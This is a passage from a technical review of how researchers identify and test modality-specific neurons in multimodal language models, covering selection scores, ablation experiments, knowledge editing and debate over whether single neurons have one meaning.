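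For each input, they average a neuron's activation over all positions. They then sort the inputs from highest average to lowest and use average precision to measure how well this order separates speech from text. For each speech input, they calculate the share of inputs up to and including that one that are speech. Average precision is the mean of these shares. With two speech inputs (S) and two text inputs (T), the order S, S, T, T scores 1, S, T, S, T scores 0.83, and T, T, S, S scores 0.42. In a large collection with equal numbers of both, a neuron that does not distinguish speech from text scores about 0.5.

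Nakai and colleagues select neurons from both ends of the ranking, because a neuron with a very low value also distinguishes the modalities. Such a neuron's activation is low whenever the input is speech.

Average precision measures how reliable a difference is, not how large it is. A neuron that averages 0.51 on every speech input and 0.50 on every text input gets a perfect score. Averaging over positions also hides brief responses. A neuron that fires strongly on one word in a long sentence may have an unremarkable average, but Xu and colleagues' method would still count the sentence among the neuron's strongest samples because of that word.

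The researchers used 1,000 sentences in each of six languages and generated the speech with a synthetic voice. In the decoder, nearly all the neurons that best distinguished speech from text were in the key and value projections of the cross-attention, through which the decoder receives the encoders' output. Only one of the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, and none of the 1,000 lowest-ranked, came from a feed-forward layer. The neurons selected for text were concentrated in a few layers, while those for speech were spread more widely across layers.

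This is compatible with the finding that LLaVA-1.5 has visual neurons in its feed-forward layers. Nakai and colleagues count any hidden dimension of an intermediate activation as a neuron, including those in attention. The models also process their inputs differently. LLaVA's feed-forward layers process visual tokens directly, whereas SeamlessM4T's decoder runs its feed-forward layers only on the text it is writing and processes the encoded speech in the key and value projections. A feed-forward neuron could also distinguish the modalities fairly well but be left off the list because 1,000 attention neurons distinguished them better.

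They replaced the selected neurons' activations with their median values to find out what the neurons do. Text-to-text translation collapsed whether they replaced 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 neurons, and speech-to-text translation deteriorated at the larger numbers. Replacing random neurons did damage that grew gradually with the number replaced.

Nakai and colleagues attribute the collapse to the intervention being concentrated on a small number of critical components. They compared the selected neurons with random neurons from the whole network, so they cannot separate the effect of the selected neurons' selectivity from the effect of their location. Random neurons from the same key and value projections would be a better control. The paper is also inconsistent about the result, because its limitations section describes the effects of the selected neurons as comparatively weak.

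### MINER's importance scores

*MINER* presents a method for choosing neurons that matter for a modality and applies it to Qwen2-VL and Qwen2-Audio. It argues that firing probability alone is a poor measure, because one neuron may fire often but weakly and contribute little, while another fires rarely but strongly. The method first separates each sample's tokens into text, image, video, audio and "special" tokens (the separators and placeholders that a model inserts). Zhao and colleagues leave such markers out.

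For each kind of token, the method then calculates up to five measures from a neuron's activations:

- **Prob:** the share of tokens on which the activation is above zero.
- **Mean:** the average activation.
- **Max:** the highest activation.
- **Attn-Q:** an average in which a token counts for more if other tokens pay it more attention.
- **Attn-K:** an average in which a token counts for more if it pays more attention to other tokens.

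The importance score is a weighted sum of these measures. Equal weights give them equal influence only if the measures are on the same scale, because a firing probability cannot exceed 1 and a maximum activation can be much higher.

The attention measures may add little beyond the plain mean. The published formulas compute the weights by applying a softmax to attention values that have already been through one. Those values lie between 0 and 1, so no token can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. If one of 576 visual tokens received half of all the attention and the others almost none, its weight would be 0.29%, compared to 0.17% for each of the rest. Attn-Q would then be close to the plain mean. In *MINER*'s tests, masking neurons selected with either attention measure did almost exactly the same damage as masking neurons selected with the mean.

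The method first combines the activations on all tokens of one modality in a sample into one score, so a picture with many visual tokens has no more influence than a picture with few. It then adds these scores over all samples and datasets instead of averaging them, so larger datasets have more influence. The totals for text can also be higher because nearly every sample contains text, while only some contain images.

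Changing the combination of datasets changed which neurons the researchers selected. Their nearly image-only collection paired COCO pictures with the same captioning request every time, and they suggest that this repetition made the selection of text neurons worse.

The last stage uses the scores to choose up to K neurons. *MINER* compares four strategies, which differ in whether each layer and each modality gets an equal quota. The last column shows what each strategy would mean when selecting 2% of the neurons in LLaVA-1.5 7B, with text, image and special tokens as the modalities.

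| Strategy | Equal quota for each layer | Equal quota for each modality | Neurons chosen in LLaVA-1.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Yes | Yes | 73 for each modality in each layer |
| LA-MU | No | Yes | 2,348 for each modality |
| LU-MA | Yes | No | 220 in each layer |
| Adaptive | No | No | 7,045 in total |

If a researcher selects the same number of visual neurons in every layer, say 73, the researcher cannot tell from the result which layers contain the most. Without such a quota, layers with generally larger activations will supply more of the selected neurons, whether or not those layers are more specialised.

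The neurons that *MINER* selects for images are more accurately described as "important for images" than "specific to images", because the image score uses only the activations on image tokens and does not subtract those on text. A neuron that fires strongly on every token can therefore rank near the top for both modalities, and the researchers acknowledge that overlap can make the final number of neurons smaller than K.

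The method also assumes that most information stays within tokens of the same modality as it passes through the layers. As evidence, the researchers report that tokens attend far more to tokens of their own modality than to others. But attention weights show how strongly one position draws on another, not what information is transferred, and small transfers can add up over many layers. *MINER* lists this exchange between modalities among its limitations.

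### Contribution to the answer

The scores so far measure how a neuron responds to input, sometimes weighted by attention. Attribution methods instead estimate how much a neuron contributed to a particular output. Fang, Bi and colleagues (2024) present one such method for multimodal models, NAM, in *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. They use it to identify the knowledge that neurons have learned in each modality. They also use these attributions in a method for editing a model's knowledge.

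After researchers edit a fact in a multimodal model, the model may give the new answer when its input includes the picture but the old answer when the question is in text alone. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether the model uses different neurons in the two cases.

They took their score from *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers*. For a neuron and a possible next token t,

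score = a × (w · u)

Here a is the neuron's activation at the last position of the input, w is the neuron's row of the output matrix W₂, and u is the vector the model uses to score token t. Each unit of activation directly raises the score of t by the dot product w · u. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a dot product of 0.5 contributes 1.0 to the score, while one with an activation of 10 and a dot product of 0.01 contributes only 0.1.

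Fu and colleagues write the formula for a layer without a gate. In a gated layer, *a* should be the value after the second multiplication. The score also covers only a neuron's direct contribution to the answer, not what it contributes through later layers or by changing an earlier position that the last position then attends to.

The researchers adapted facts from an existing benchmark and asked about each in three ways. One example asks for the Angora rabbit's country of origin. The text question names the rabbit and has no picture, the image question shows it and asks about "the rabbit in the photo", and the multimodal question includes both the picture and the name. For each version, they ranked all neurons by their contribution and compared the top 50, 100 and 1,000.

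In InstructBLIP, the overlap between the text and image lists was 0.018 for the top 50 neurons and 0.022 for the top 1,000. In Qwen-VL it was around 0.3. The paper describes the overlap in LLaVA-1.5 as remarkably low but gives no number in the text. It concludes that each modality has a separate pathway for knowledge of the same entity.

The paper does not give a formula for overlap. In Qwen-VL, an overlap of 0.3 means the lists share 30% of their neurons if it is a simple proportion, but about 46% if it is a Jaccard index. For the top 50 neurons in InstructBLIP, the reported overlap means one or two shared neurons by either formula. That is still over 100 times what two random lists of 50 would share on average, since the backbone has 352,256 neurons.

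Part of the difference may come from the mere presence of a picture. In InstructBLIP, the multimodal question names the entity just as the text question does, yet its list of neurons overlaps with the image list by about 0.93 and shares almost nothing with the text list. The model may retrieve knowledge differently when given a picture of the rabbit, as Fu and colleagues argue, or any picture might change which neurons are active at the last position.

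One of their own examples is some evidence for the second explanation. For the rabbit question, the top text neuron in InstructBLIP promotes country names such as England, Australia and Germany. The top neuron for the image and multimodal versions promotes "hole", "golf" and "course", which are unrelated to the question. In LLaVA-1.5, the text and multimodal versions have the same top neuron, which promotes "country" and "nations".

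One control would be to ask the text question with an irrelevant or blank picture. If the resulting list of neurons resembled the image list, the presence of a picture would explain much of the gap between the text and image lists. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) notes that little work has explored how activations shift when visual input is added to identical text. A second control would be to compare the lists from two wordings of the same text question. If those lists overlapped by only 0.4, an overlap of 0.3 between text and image would be unremarkable.

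### What editing the selected neurons achieved

Fu and colleagues used the lists in an editing method called DECODE. For each fact, it selects the top 20 neurons per modality in InstructBLIP and the top 40 in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, then adds a trained correction to those neurons' rows of W₂. One step trains the text neurons on text questions, and another trains the visual neurons on image questions. In both steps, a penalty discourages changes to unrelated answers.

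They compared it to FiNE, an earlier method that also edits selected neurons but learns from multimodal questions. The table shows how often each edited model gave exactly the new answer.

| Model | Editing method | Text-only question (%) | Multimodal question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | FiNE | 68.3 | 86.5 |
| InstructBLIP | DECODE | 96.3 | 91.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | FiNE | 92.7 | 97.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | DECODE | 94.5 | 91.1 |
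| Qwen-VL | FiNE | 79.8 | 92.3 |
| Qwen-VL | DECODE | 92.7 | 97.6 |

DECODE greatly improved text-only answers in InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL. In LLaVA-1.5, FiNE already did well on text-only questions, and DECODE did worse than FiNE on multimodal ones. DECODE's main advantage in that model was that it changed unrelated answers less. It scored about 54 to 56 on the paper's measure of similarity between answers before and after editing, compared with 28 to 34 for FiNE.

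DECODE also trains on text questions, which would help with text-only answers regardless of which neurons it changed. Better evidence for the neuron lists comes from a test on InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, where editing the text and visual neurons in separate steps gave a better average result than editing those in the multimodal list or the combined list.

The results after only one of the two steps are harder to reconcile with separate pathways. In InstructBLIP, changing only the visual neurons, with training on image questions, made 86.7% of text-only answers correct, about the same as for multimodal questions (84.0%), although the text and visual lists shared almost no neurons. In LLaVA-1.5, the same step produced 63.9% correct text-only answers and 88.5% correct multimodal ones. Changing only the text neurons produced 65.9% correct text-only answers and 25.8% correct multimodal ones. Editing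 the neurons on one list can therefore change answers that supposedly depend on the other, even when the lists barely overlap. The text question may activate many of the edited neurons without ranking them among its top contributors.

The score also rewards neurons for promoting a particular token, whether or not they store the relevant fact. In one failed edit, where the new answer was "New World warbler", the top text neuron promoted "war", "Ward" and "Walker", so it had probably responded to the first letters of "warbler". *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues) addresses this dependence on single tokens by using fuzzy sets, in which membership is a matter of degree, to describe how several neurons together relate to a concept.

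### Why a neuron can pass one test and fail another

The methods measure different things, and several of them were not designed to separate visual from text input.

| Method | What it measures | Which neurons it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Activations above set thresholds in the 50 strongest image-text pairs | Those that respond to one modality in most of these pairs |
| Entropy, as in *MMNeuron* | Relative firing probabilities | Those that fire mainly in a few categories, which are visual domains in this case |
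| Margin, as in Zhao and colleagues | Difference between the two highest firing probabilities | Those that fire much more often in one category, here a culture |
| Nakai and colleagues | Order of the inputs by average activation | Those that reliably distinguish speech from text |
| *MINER* | Frequency and strength of activation on one modality's tokens | Those with high scores for a modality, even if they score highly for others too |
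| NAM, by Fang and colleagues | Contribution to the output | Those with knowledge specific to a modality |
| Fu and colleagues | Direct contribution to the answer at the last position | Those that contribute most when the question comes as text, with an image, or both |

Thresholds account for some of the disagreements. Suppose a neuron's activation is slightly above zero on half of all visual tokens and half of all text tokens, but rises above 5 only on a few image patches. Its firing probabilities are equal, so its margin is zero and its entropy is as high as possible. But its strongest responses are all to images, so Xu and colleagues would call it visual.

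Other disagreements arise because only some methods compare the modalities. If a neuron fires strongly on every token, *MINER* can select it for both images and text. Its margin would be close to zero, and Xu and colleagues would call it multi-modal.

The position in the input matters most when comparing any of these scores to that of Fu and colleagues. The last position holds a text token even when the question is about an image. A neuron could be inactive on every image patch and still rank as visual by their score, because it promotes the right answer after attention has carried information from the image to the end of the question. The same neuron could be a text neuron by the rules of Xu and colleagues. Conversely, a neuron that is active on image patches but inactive at the last position has a direct contribution of zero, though it might still be essential to the answer if attention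 carries what it added at those patches to later positions.

Researchers have mostly compared selection methods by their effects rather than by which neurons they select. *MINER* compares its measures by how much damage masking does, and Zhao and colleagues compare theirs by the loss of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues also show that, in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, selecting by difference from the mean yields few neurons in layers 15 to 18, while selecting by margin yields neurons spread more evenly over the middle and later layers. The two sets must therefore differ, but neither paper reports in its main results how many neurons two methods have in common.

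Comparing the selection rules directly would need little more than one stored set of activations. A researcher would apply each rule to the same neurons and samples, select equally large sets, and calculate the overlap for each pair. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, two random selections of 1% contain 3,523 neurons each and share about 35, a Jaccard overlap of 0.005. Methods that favour the same layers will overlap more than that even if their choices within each layer are unrelated, so a better baseline draws random neurons from each layer in the same numbers as the methods did.

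## Testing whether the assigned types are right

A neuron's type describes when it fires or how much it seems to contribute. Researchers test whether a model depends on neurons for images or for text by ablation, which means setting a group of them to zero and measuring how much the model's performance drops. If the labels are right, removing visual neurons should lower scores on image tasks and leave text tasks almost unchanged, and removing text neurons should do the reverse. Removing a random group with the same number of neurons in each layer should have little effect on either. None of the studies below ran all of these comparisons, so their evidence for the visual and text labels is weaker than it appears from their headline results.

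### Designing a fair comparison

Image tasks require the model to read a question and write an answer, so removing text neurons will usually lower its score even if it still processes the picture normally. A researcher can allow for this by asking each question twice, once with the picture and once with a written description that contains the answer, so that only the source of the information differs.

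Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions correctly, whether it gets the picture or the description. If removing a group of neurons lowers this to 50% with the picture and 69% with the description, the group has a role specific to images. If both scores fall to 50%, the neurons matter, but the result doesn't show that they are specific to one modality. Removing text neurons might lower the scores to 60% with the picture and 45% with the description, because the model has to read the question in both versions and the description in only one.

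The random group should match the selected neurons in size, layers and how strongly they fire. Xu and colleagues' rules require a visual or text neuron to pass an activation threshold, but a random group includes many neurons that fire weakly. Disabling visual neurons could therefore do more damage than disabling a random group only because the visual neurons fire more strongly.

A more precise test sets a neuron to zero only on visual tokens, or only on text tokens. Zeroing a visual neuron on text tokens should change the answer very little, while zeroing it on visual tokens should affect the answer unless the neuron is in the last layer. A last-layer neuron's output on a visual token can't affect the answer, because no later attention step uses it and the model predicts each word from the final position. A last-layer neuron that fires only on image patches therefore counts as visual under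 Xu and colleagues' rules, even though removing it wouldn't change the answer.

A small drop in performance after removing neurons does not prove that their label is wrong, because other neurons with similar activations may make up for them. Removing whole groups is therefore a safer test than removing single neurons.

### Pruning unknown neurons

Xu and colleagues ablated only one of their four types, the unknown neurons, whose strongest responses mostly stay below the thresholds for both visual and text tokens. They tested LLaVA-1.5 7B on 1,000 question-answering items from COCO and had GPT-4 judge the answers. They first ablated every neuron with a share of at least 0.9 for the unknown type, then lowered this cut-off in steps to 0.6. At each step, they also ablated the same percentage of neurons at random.

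| Neurons removed (%) | Accuracy without unknown neurons (%) | Accuracy without random neurons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| 3.2 | 64.1 | 62.9 |
| 6.4 | 61.3 | 57.7 |
| 10.2 | 60.3 | 55.9 |
| 14.6 | 58.9 | 54.3 |

At every step, removing unknown neurons reduced accuracy a little over half as much as removing random ones. They therefore matter less than the average neuron, but they still contribute. Xu and colleagues suggest that unknown neurons may be redundant units that training did not optimise well, but this is hard to reconcile with the loss of 6.7 points at the last step.

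The thresholds are another possible explanation. A neuron whose activation reaches 20 on a single word and stays near zero everywhere else counts as unknown, because one strongly activated token is too few to assign it a type. The neuron could still be important to an answer.

With 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 64% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 1.2-point gap at the first step could be chance. The 4.6-point gap at the last step is more convincing. But Xu and colleagues give a single figure for each random removal, without the spread over repeated draws, and they do not mention matching the layers.

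The experiment tests only the unknown label. Xu and colleagues did not remove visual or text neurons, and they tested only visual question answering, so the results can't show whether any group of neurons affects one modality and spares the other.

### Masking 2% of the neurons with MINER

*MINER* selects neurons by their importance for each modality's tokens. It sets 2% of the neurons to zero in Qwen2-VL and Qwen2-Audio and reports large losses in performance. It chooses a separate group of neurons, or mask, from each dataset and each combination of datasets. The table shows the Qwen2-Audio results for masks chosen from a single dataset. MMLU is a text-only multiple-choice exam, LibriSpeech tests the transcription of speech, and VocalSound tests the recognition of sounds such as coughs.

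| Dataset used to choose the mask | MMLU | LibriSpeech | VocalSound | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| MMLU | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| LibriSpeech | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| VocalSound | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

The paper's main result for this model is the fall in the average from 0.69 to 0.31, but the scores in the separate columns are the opposite of what modality-specific neurons should produce. The masks chosen on audio data wiped out the text exam score but left most of the speech transcription intact. Every mask that used audio data, alone or in combination, left the LibriSpeech transcription score between 0.81 and 0.87. The mask chosen on the text exam did by far the most damage to transcription.

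The main experiments switch off the neurons for all modalities together, which partly explains these results. LibriSpeech and VocalSound samples contain a written instruction and special tokens as well as audio, so a mask chosen on them includes neurons selected for all three. Any of these groups could have caused the failure on MMLU. Transcription requires the model to write a lot of text, which may be why the MMLU mask harmed it so much.

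The MMLU scores are also too low to measure lost knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing would give about 0.25. A score of 0.01 suggests the model stopped giving answers in a format that could be scored, although it could still transcribe most speech. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters, instead of scoring its written output, would show whether it still ranked the right answer highest.

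The tests for Qwen2-VL were questions about text in images (TextVQA), image captioning, MMLU and questions about videos (MSVD-QA). The caption column shows how similar in meaning the model's captions are to the reference captions.

| Dataset used to choose the mask | TextVQA | Captions | MMLU | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| TextVQA | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
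| COCO captions | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| MMLU | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| MSVD-QA | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

The MMLU mask comes closest to a test of text neurons, because MMLU has no pictures or videos and so only text neurons could be selected from it. Applying the mask lowered the MMLU score by 0.10 and had little effect on the questions about pictures and videos, as expected if the neurons are specific to text. But it also lowered caption similarity by 0.09, and every mask chosen on pictures or videos lowered the MMLU score more than the MMLU mask did. The COCO mask, for example, lowered it by 0.17 but did not harm performance on the video questions.

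In one experiment, the researchers masked the neurons for text, images and special tokens separately. Performance fell further as they masked more of these groups. They measured this only on image captioning, so they did not test whether masking the image neurons would leave performance on a text-only task unchanged.

In the random control for Qwen2-VL, removing 2% of the neurons left the score at 0.89 or 0.90, the level of the unmasked model on TextVQA. The selected neurons therefore matter more than random ones, but how much more depends on how the researchers scored and selected them. Of the 40 combinations of scoring and selection rules they tried, 37 left the score at 0.80 or higher, and one lowered it to 0.17. That combination averaged a neuron's mean and maximum activation and set no quota for any layer or modality, while the same scores with other quotas left the model above 0.80.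 The score may have fallen so far in this one case because the mask happened to include a few neurons that the model needs for every task.

### Five neurons that can disable LLaVA-1.5

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025; presented at an ICML workshop in 2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, found such neurons in LLaVA-1.5 7B. They gave the model 300 pictures from each of ten categories, such as dogs, cars and cups, and asked it to describe the object. They ranked its neurons by activation size, set them to zero one after another, and tested the model on another 100 pictures from each category.

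They tracked perplexity and the CLIP score. Perplexity is low when a model assigns high probability to a text, and it rises sharply when the model's language breaks down. The CLIP score measures how well a description matches its picture. They defined collapse as perplexity rising at least tenfold within one step, together with a CLIP score of 22 or lower.

Removing five neurons, three in layer 1 and two in layer 30 (counting layers from zero), was enough to stop the model from producing usable text. For pictures of dogs, perplexity rose from 2.2 to 8,820. Removing the same five neurons caused this collapse in all ten categories, but removing five random neurons had a negligible effect.

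The abstract gives a smaller number, four, which refers to four of the 4,096 coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output rather than to hidden neurons. Each coordinate sums contributions from all 11,008 hidden neurons in the layer. A researcher who wants to repeat the experiment on hidden neurons should start from the five.

The collapse affected text-only input as much as input with a picture, so the five neurons are not specific to images, although Lu, Tang and Cavallaro found them using pictures. Suppose a researcher ranked neurons by their activation on pictures, removed the top 2%, and tested the model only on picture questions. The removed neurons would probably include all five, and the score would drop to almost nothing. A random 2% would almost never include all five, so the random control would show no such drop. The researcher might then mistake the loss of the model's ability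 to write for a loss of visual neurons.

These neurons can also distort a random control. A random sample of 6.4% of the neurons has about a 28% chance of including at least one of the five, and a sample of 14.6% has about a 55% chance. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro found that the CLIP score already declined as they removed the first four. When Xu and colleagues removed random neurons from LLaVA-1.5, some of the drop in accuracy could have come from removing one of these five. Averaging over 20 or more random groups would reduce this problem, as would keeping the five neurons in every condition.

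InstructBLIP took many more neurons to collapse, between 1,200 and 10,600 depending on the category. It may not be more robust, though, because its neurons were ranked differently, by activation multiplied by the gradient, which estimates how much a change in the neuron would affect the model's error. That ranking may have placed its most important neurons further down the list. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro acknowledge that their method does not guarantee finding the smallest group of neurons that causes a collapse.

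They also masked the parts of LLaVA-1.5 that process the image before it reaches the backbone. The CLIP score fell below 22 only after they masked 61–97% of the connector's units or 17–30% of the vision encoder's, and perplexity never rose by more than about a factor of five. The model could still write, but its descriptions no longer matched the pictures. This is the pattern to look for when masking visual neurons in the backbone.

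A drop in CLIP score with stable perplexity can have causes other than a loss of visual information. Removing the first four of LLaVA-1.5's five critical neurons lowered its CLIP score from 31 to 21 while perplexity stayed stable, but the drop came from stray, unintelligible fragments in the output. Reading a sample of the answers is the simplest way to distinguish such fragments from a fluent description of the wrong object.

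### Scoring neurons by the attention heads they depend on

Ranking neurons by activation may also miss many of those that matter for an answer. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, propose an alternative called HONES. The attention part of each layer consists of several heads, each of which moves information between positions in its own way. HONES looks for neurons that pass on what the most important heads have collected:

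1. It replaces one head's output with the average of the other heads' outputs and measures how much the task score falls. It does this for every head and keeps the most important ones, 30 in LLaVA-1.5 and 25 in Qwen2.5-VL.
2. It calculates how much each neuron directly contributes to the correct answer at the last position of the input, much like the score that Fu and colleagues used.
3. It disrupts each important head again and records how much each neuron's contribution falls. The neuron's final score is the average fall, with more weight for the more important heads.

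Wang, Hu and Jiang tested the method on 12,000 COCO pictures, using 7,000 to choose neurons and 3,000 others to measure the effect of removing them. Each picture came with four tasks: answering a question, reading a marked piece of text, writing a caption, and picking the matching caption from 50 candidates. The table shows the average drop in score, as a percentage of the original, when they removed the top 1% of neurons.

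| How the neurons were chosen | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| HONES | 18.4 | 21.9 |
| HONES without the attention heads | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| Mean activation | 8.9 | 12.0 |
| Activation probability | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Entropy of activation probabilities | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Random | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Removing the neurons HONES selected hurt performance more than removing those chosen by any of the activation rankings, mostly because HONES takes attention heads into account. In a second test, Wang, Hu and Jiang kept all weights fixed and learned a multiplier for each neuron in a selected group. This raised LLaVA-1.5's average score from 0.572 to 0.595, while multipliers on random neurons left it at 0.572.

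The activation rankings in this comparison are weaker evidence about the original methods. Wang, Hu and Jiang credit mean activation to Xu and colleagues, activation probability to *MINER* and entropy to *MMNeuron*. But their version of mean activation takes a neuron's highest value on each input, regardless of modality, and averages these values. Xu and colleagues do not select neurons this way, so the result does not test their visual and text labels. The version of activation probability also leaves out *MINER*'s separate scores for each modality.

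The text-reading results also probably contain a copying error. For all three activation rankings, the two models have the same reported losses to two decimal places (10.40, 15.50 and −1.87). Different models are very unlikely to match this closely by chance, and the averages in the table include these numbers.

HONES identifies neurons that matter for a task rather than for a modality, and all four tasks involve a picture. Like the score of Fu and colleagues, it misses any neuron that fires only on image patches.

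One of its findings does help with designing a test of modality types. Removing neurons shared by several tasks generally caused more damage than removing neurons specific to a single task, especially when question answering was among the tasks. If a visual group and a text group have neurons in common, removing either group could harm both kinds of task because of the shared neurons alone. Researchers should therefore separately test the neurons found only in the visual group, only in the text group, and in both.

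### Explaining neurons and predicting their activations

Xu and colleagues also tried to describe what individual neurons respond to. They adapted a method from *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, a 2023 OpenAI project on text-only models. One model writes an explanation of a neuron, another uses the explanation to predict where the neuron will fire, and the researchers compare the prediction with the neuron's real activations.

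For a visual neuron, GPT-4o sees five pictures in which each patch is more visible the more strongly the neuron fires on it. GPT-4o then describes in one sentence what the neuron seems to respond to. This works better than showing it the unmodified pictures. For example, GPT-4o described one neuron as responding to indoor settings when it saw five unmodified indoor scenes, but identified lamps when it could see where the neuron fired.

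A segmentation program called Grounded SAM 2 then marks the region of each test picture that fits the explanation. The predicted activation is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. For text, GPT-4o predicts an activation between 0 and 10 for each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for no linear relationship.

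Xu and colleagues scored 800 neurons of each type, chosen from those with high type probabilities. They compared explanations based on some of a neuron's 20 strongest samples with explanations based on random samples. They tested the predictions from both kinds of explanation on other samples from the top 20.

| Model | Neuron type | Explained from top samples | Explained from random samples |
|---|---|---|---|
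| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Visual | 0.160 | 0.140 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Text | 0.240 | 0.149 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Multi-modal | 0.235 | 0.175 |
| InternVL 2.5 8B | Visual | 0.148 | 0.132 |
| InternVL 2.5 8B | Text | 0.194 | 0.104 |
| InternVL 2.5 8B | Multi-modal | 0.185 | 0.154 |

For visual neurons, the explanations' correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in activations. Explanations from random samples score nearly as well, so most of the score may come from something generic. For example, many neurons might fire more on the main objects in a picture than on the background, in which case almost any explanation that names an object would score above zero. Scoring each neuron with an explanation written for a different neuron would show how much of the score is generic.

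The examples in the paper look much better than the average. The explanation of one visual neuron in layer 2 is "scenes depicting groups of people gathered together", and it scores 0.66 and 0.62 on the two pictures shown. Another explanation, about cakes and desserts, scores 0.44 and 0.31. These examples show that the method can work for some neurons, but they are weak evidence of how well it works for a typical one.

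The difference between 0.160 for visual neurons and 0.240 for text neurons doesn't show that visual neurons are harder to understand, because different programs made the predictions. The one for pictures could output only 0 or 1, so even if it marked exactly the right region, it would lose points whenever the neuron fired more strongly on some patches in that region than on others.

The scores also can't confirm that a neuron has the right type, because the type determines which tokens are used to score it. Xu and colleagues score visual neurons only on visual tokens and text neurons only on text tokens. If a supposedly visual neuron also fired strongly on words, its score would not change. To test the type, the explanation would have to predict activations on both kinds of token. The test samples would also have to include ordinary inputs, for which a good explanation should predict little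 activation.

### Whether a single neuron is the right unit

All of these tests assume that one label or sentence can describe a neuron's role. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to correspond to several features. Xu and colleagues show a text neuron that fires on "There are" and "The table" at the start of some texts but on "laptop", "monitor" and "mouse" in another.

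*NeuronScope* (2026) explains each of a neuron's meanings separately. It breaks descriptions of the neuron's activity into simple conditions, groups similar conditions, and explains each group. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, a version of the method without the final refinement step found about five groups per neuron. The number depends partly on how finely the method divides meanings. Xu and colleagues note the same difficulty with a neuron that responds to aeroplanes and airports, which could count as two concepts or as one, aviation.

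Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire who co-authored the 2023 OpenAI project, now argues that neurons are much less mixed than he once thought. The newsletter thezvi quotes at length from his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. From a preliminary audit of the text model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

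Cammarata explains the offshoots by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's meaning grows in small steps. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He also thinks a well-known neuron in the image model InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, is really a V-shape detector. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction.

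This example suggests that a pole is one of the two directions in which a neuron's value can move. If so, 90% of poles having a single function does not mean that 90% of neurons do. A neuron could have one function when its value is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, and each pole would still count as having a single function.

Cammarata also re-examined GPT-2 XL, the model studied in 2023. The earlier project had interpreted only 1.7% of its neurons. He now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Much of this increase may reflect a different standard. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, warns against directly comparing the 1.7% with the 90% reported for newer models. Still, if better tools can make sense of so many more neurons, the low explanation scores of Xu and colleagues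 could be partly due to poor explanations rather than neurons with mixed meanings.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He argues that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron might also do something different when it fires with others.

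Nanda's objection matters more for ablation than for labelling. A neuron's 50 strongest samples may reveal its main function, but setting it to zero removes all its functions. If thousands of visual neurons each have a small secondary role in text, zeroing them all could noticeably harm text tasks even if every label correctly describes the neuron's main function. Zeroing the neurons only on visual tokens would avoid most of this harm.

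Even if the technical paper Cammarata has promised confirms his estimate, it would not show whether neurons are specific to one modality. A neuron with one main job can still respond to both, as a necktie neuron does when it fires on pictures of ties and on the word. The audit also can't show how Qwen3-32B's neurons would respond to visual tokens, because the model doesn't take images. If recursive generalization is right, a text neuron might begin responding to pictures of the thing it already responds to when a model learns to process images. Auditing the same neurons before and after image training could test this.

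## Assigned types in models tuned in different ways

Xu and colleagues applied their classification to LLaVA-1.5 7B and InternVL 2.5 8B, whose developers trained it differently and on far more data. Visual neurons are more common in InternVL 2.5, and text neurons are much rarer. Xu and colleagues attribute this to training, but the two models also differ in their backbones, their encoders and how they tokenize images and text.

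### Type shares in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL 2.5

The table gives the percentage of neurons with a clear assignment, meaning that one type probability is above 0.8. The figures come from the preprint that Xu and colleagues posted in February 2025. Xu and colleagues have since revised it several times, most recently in September 2025, so anyone citing these figures should check them against the latest version.

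| Type | LLaVA-1.5 7B (%) | InternVL 2.5 8B (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4 | 8.6 | +3.2 |
| Text | 14.2 | 5.6 | −8.6 |
| Multi-modal | 5.5 | 3.5 | −2.0 |
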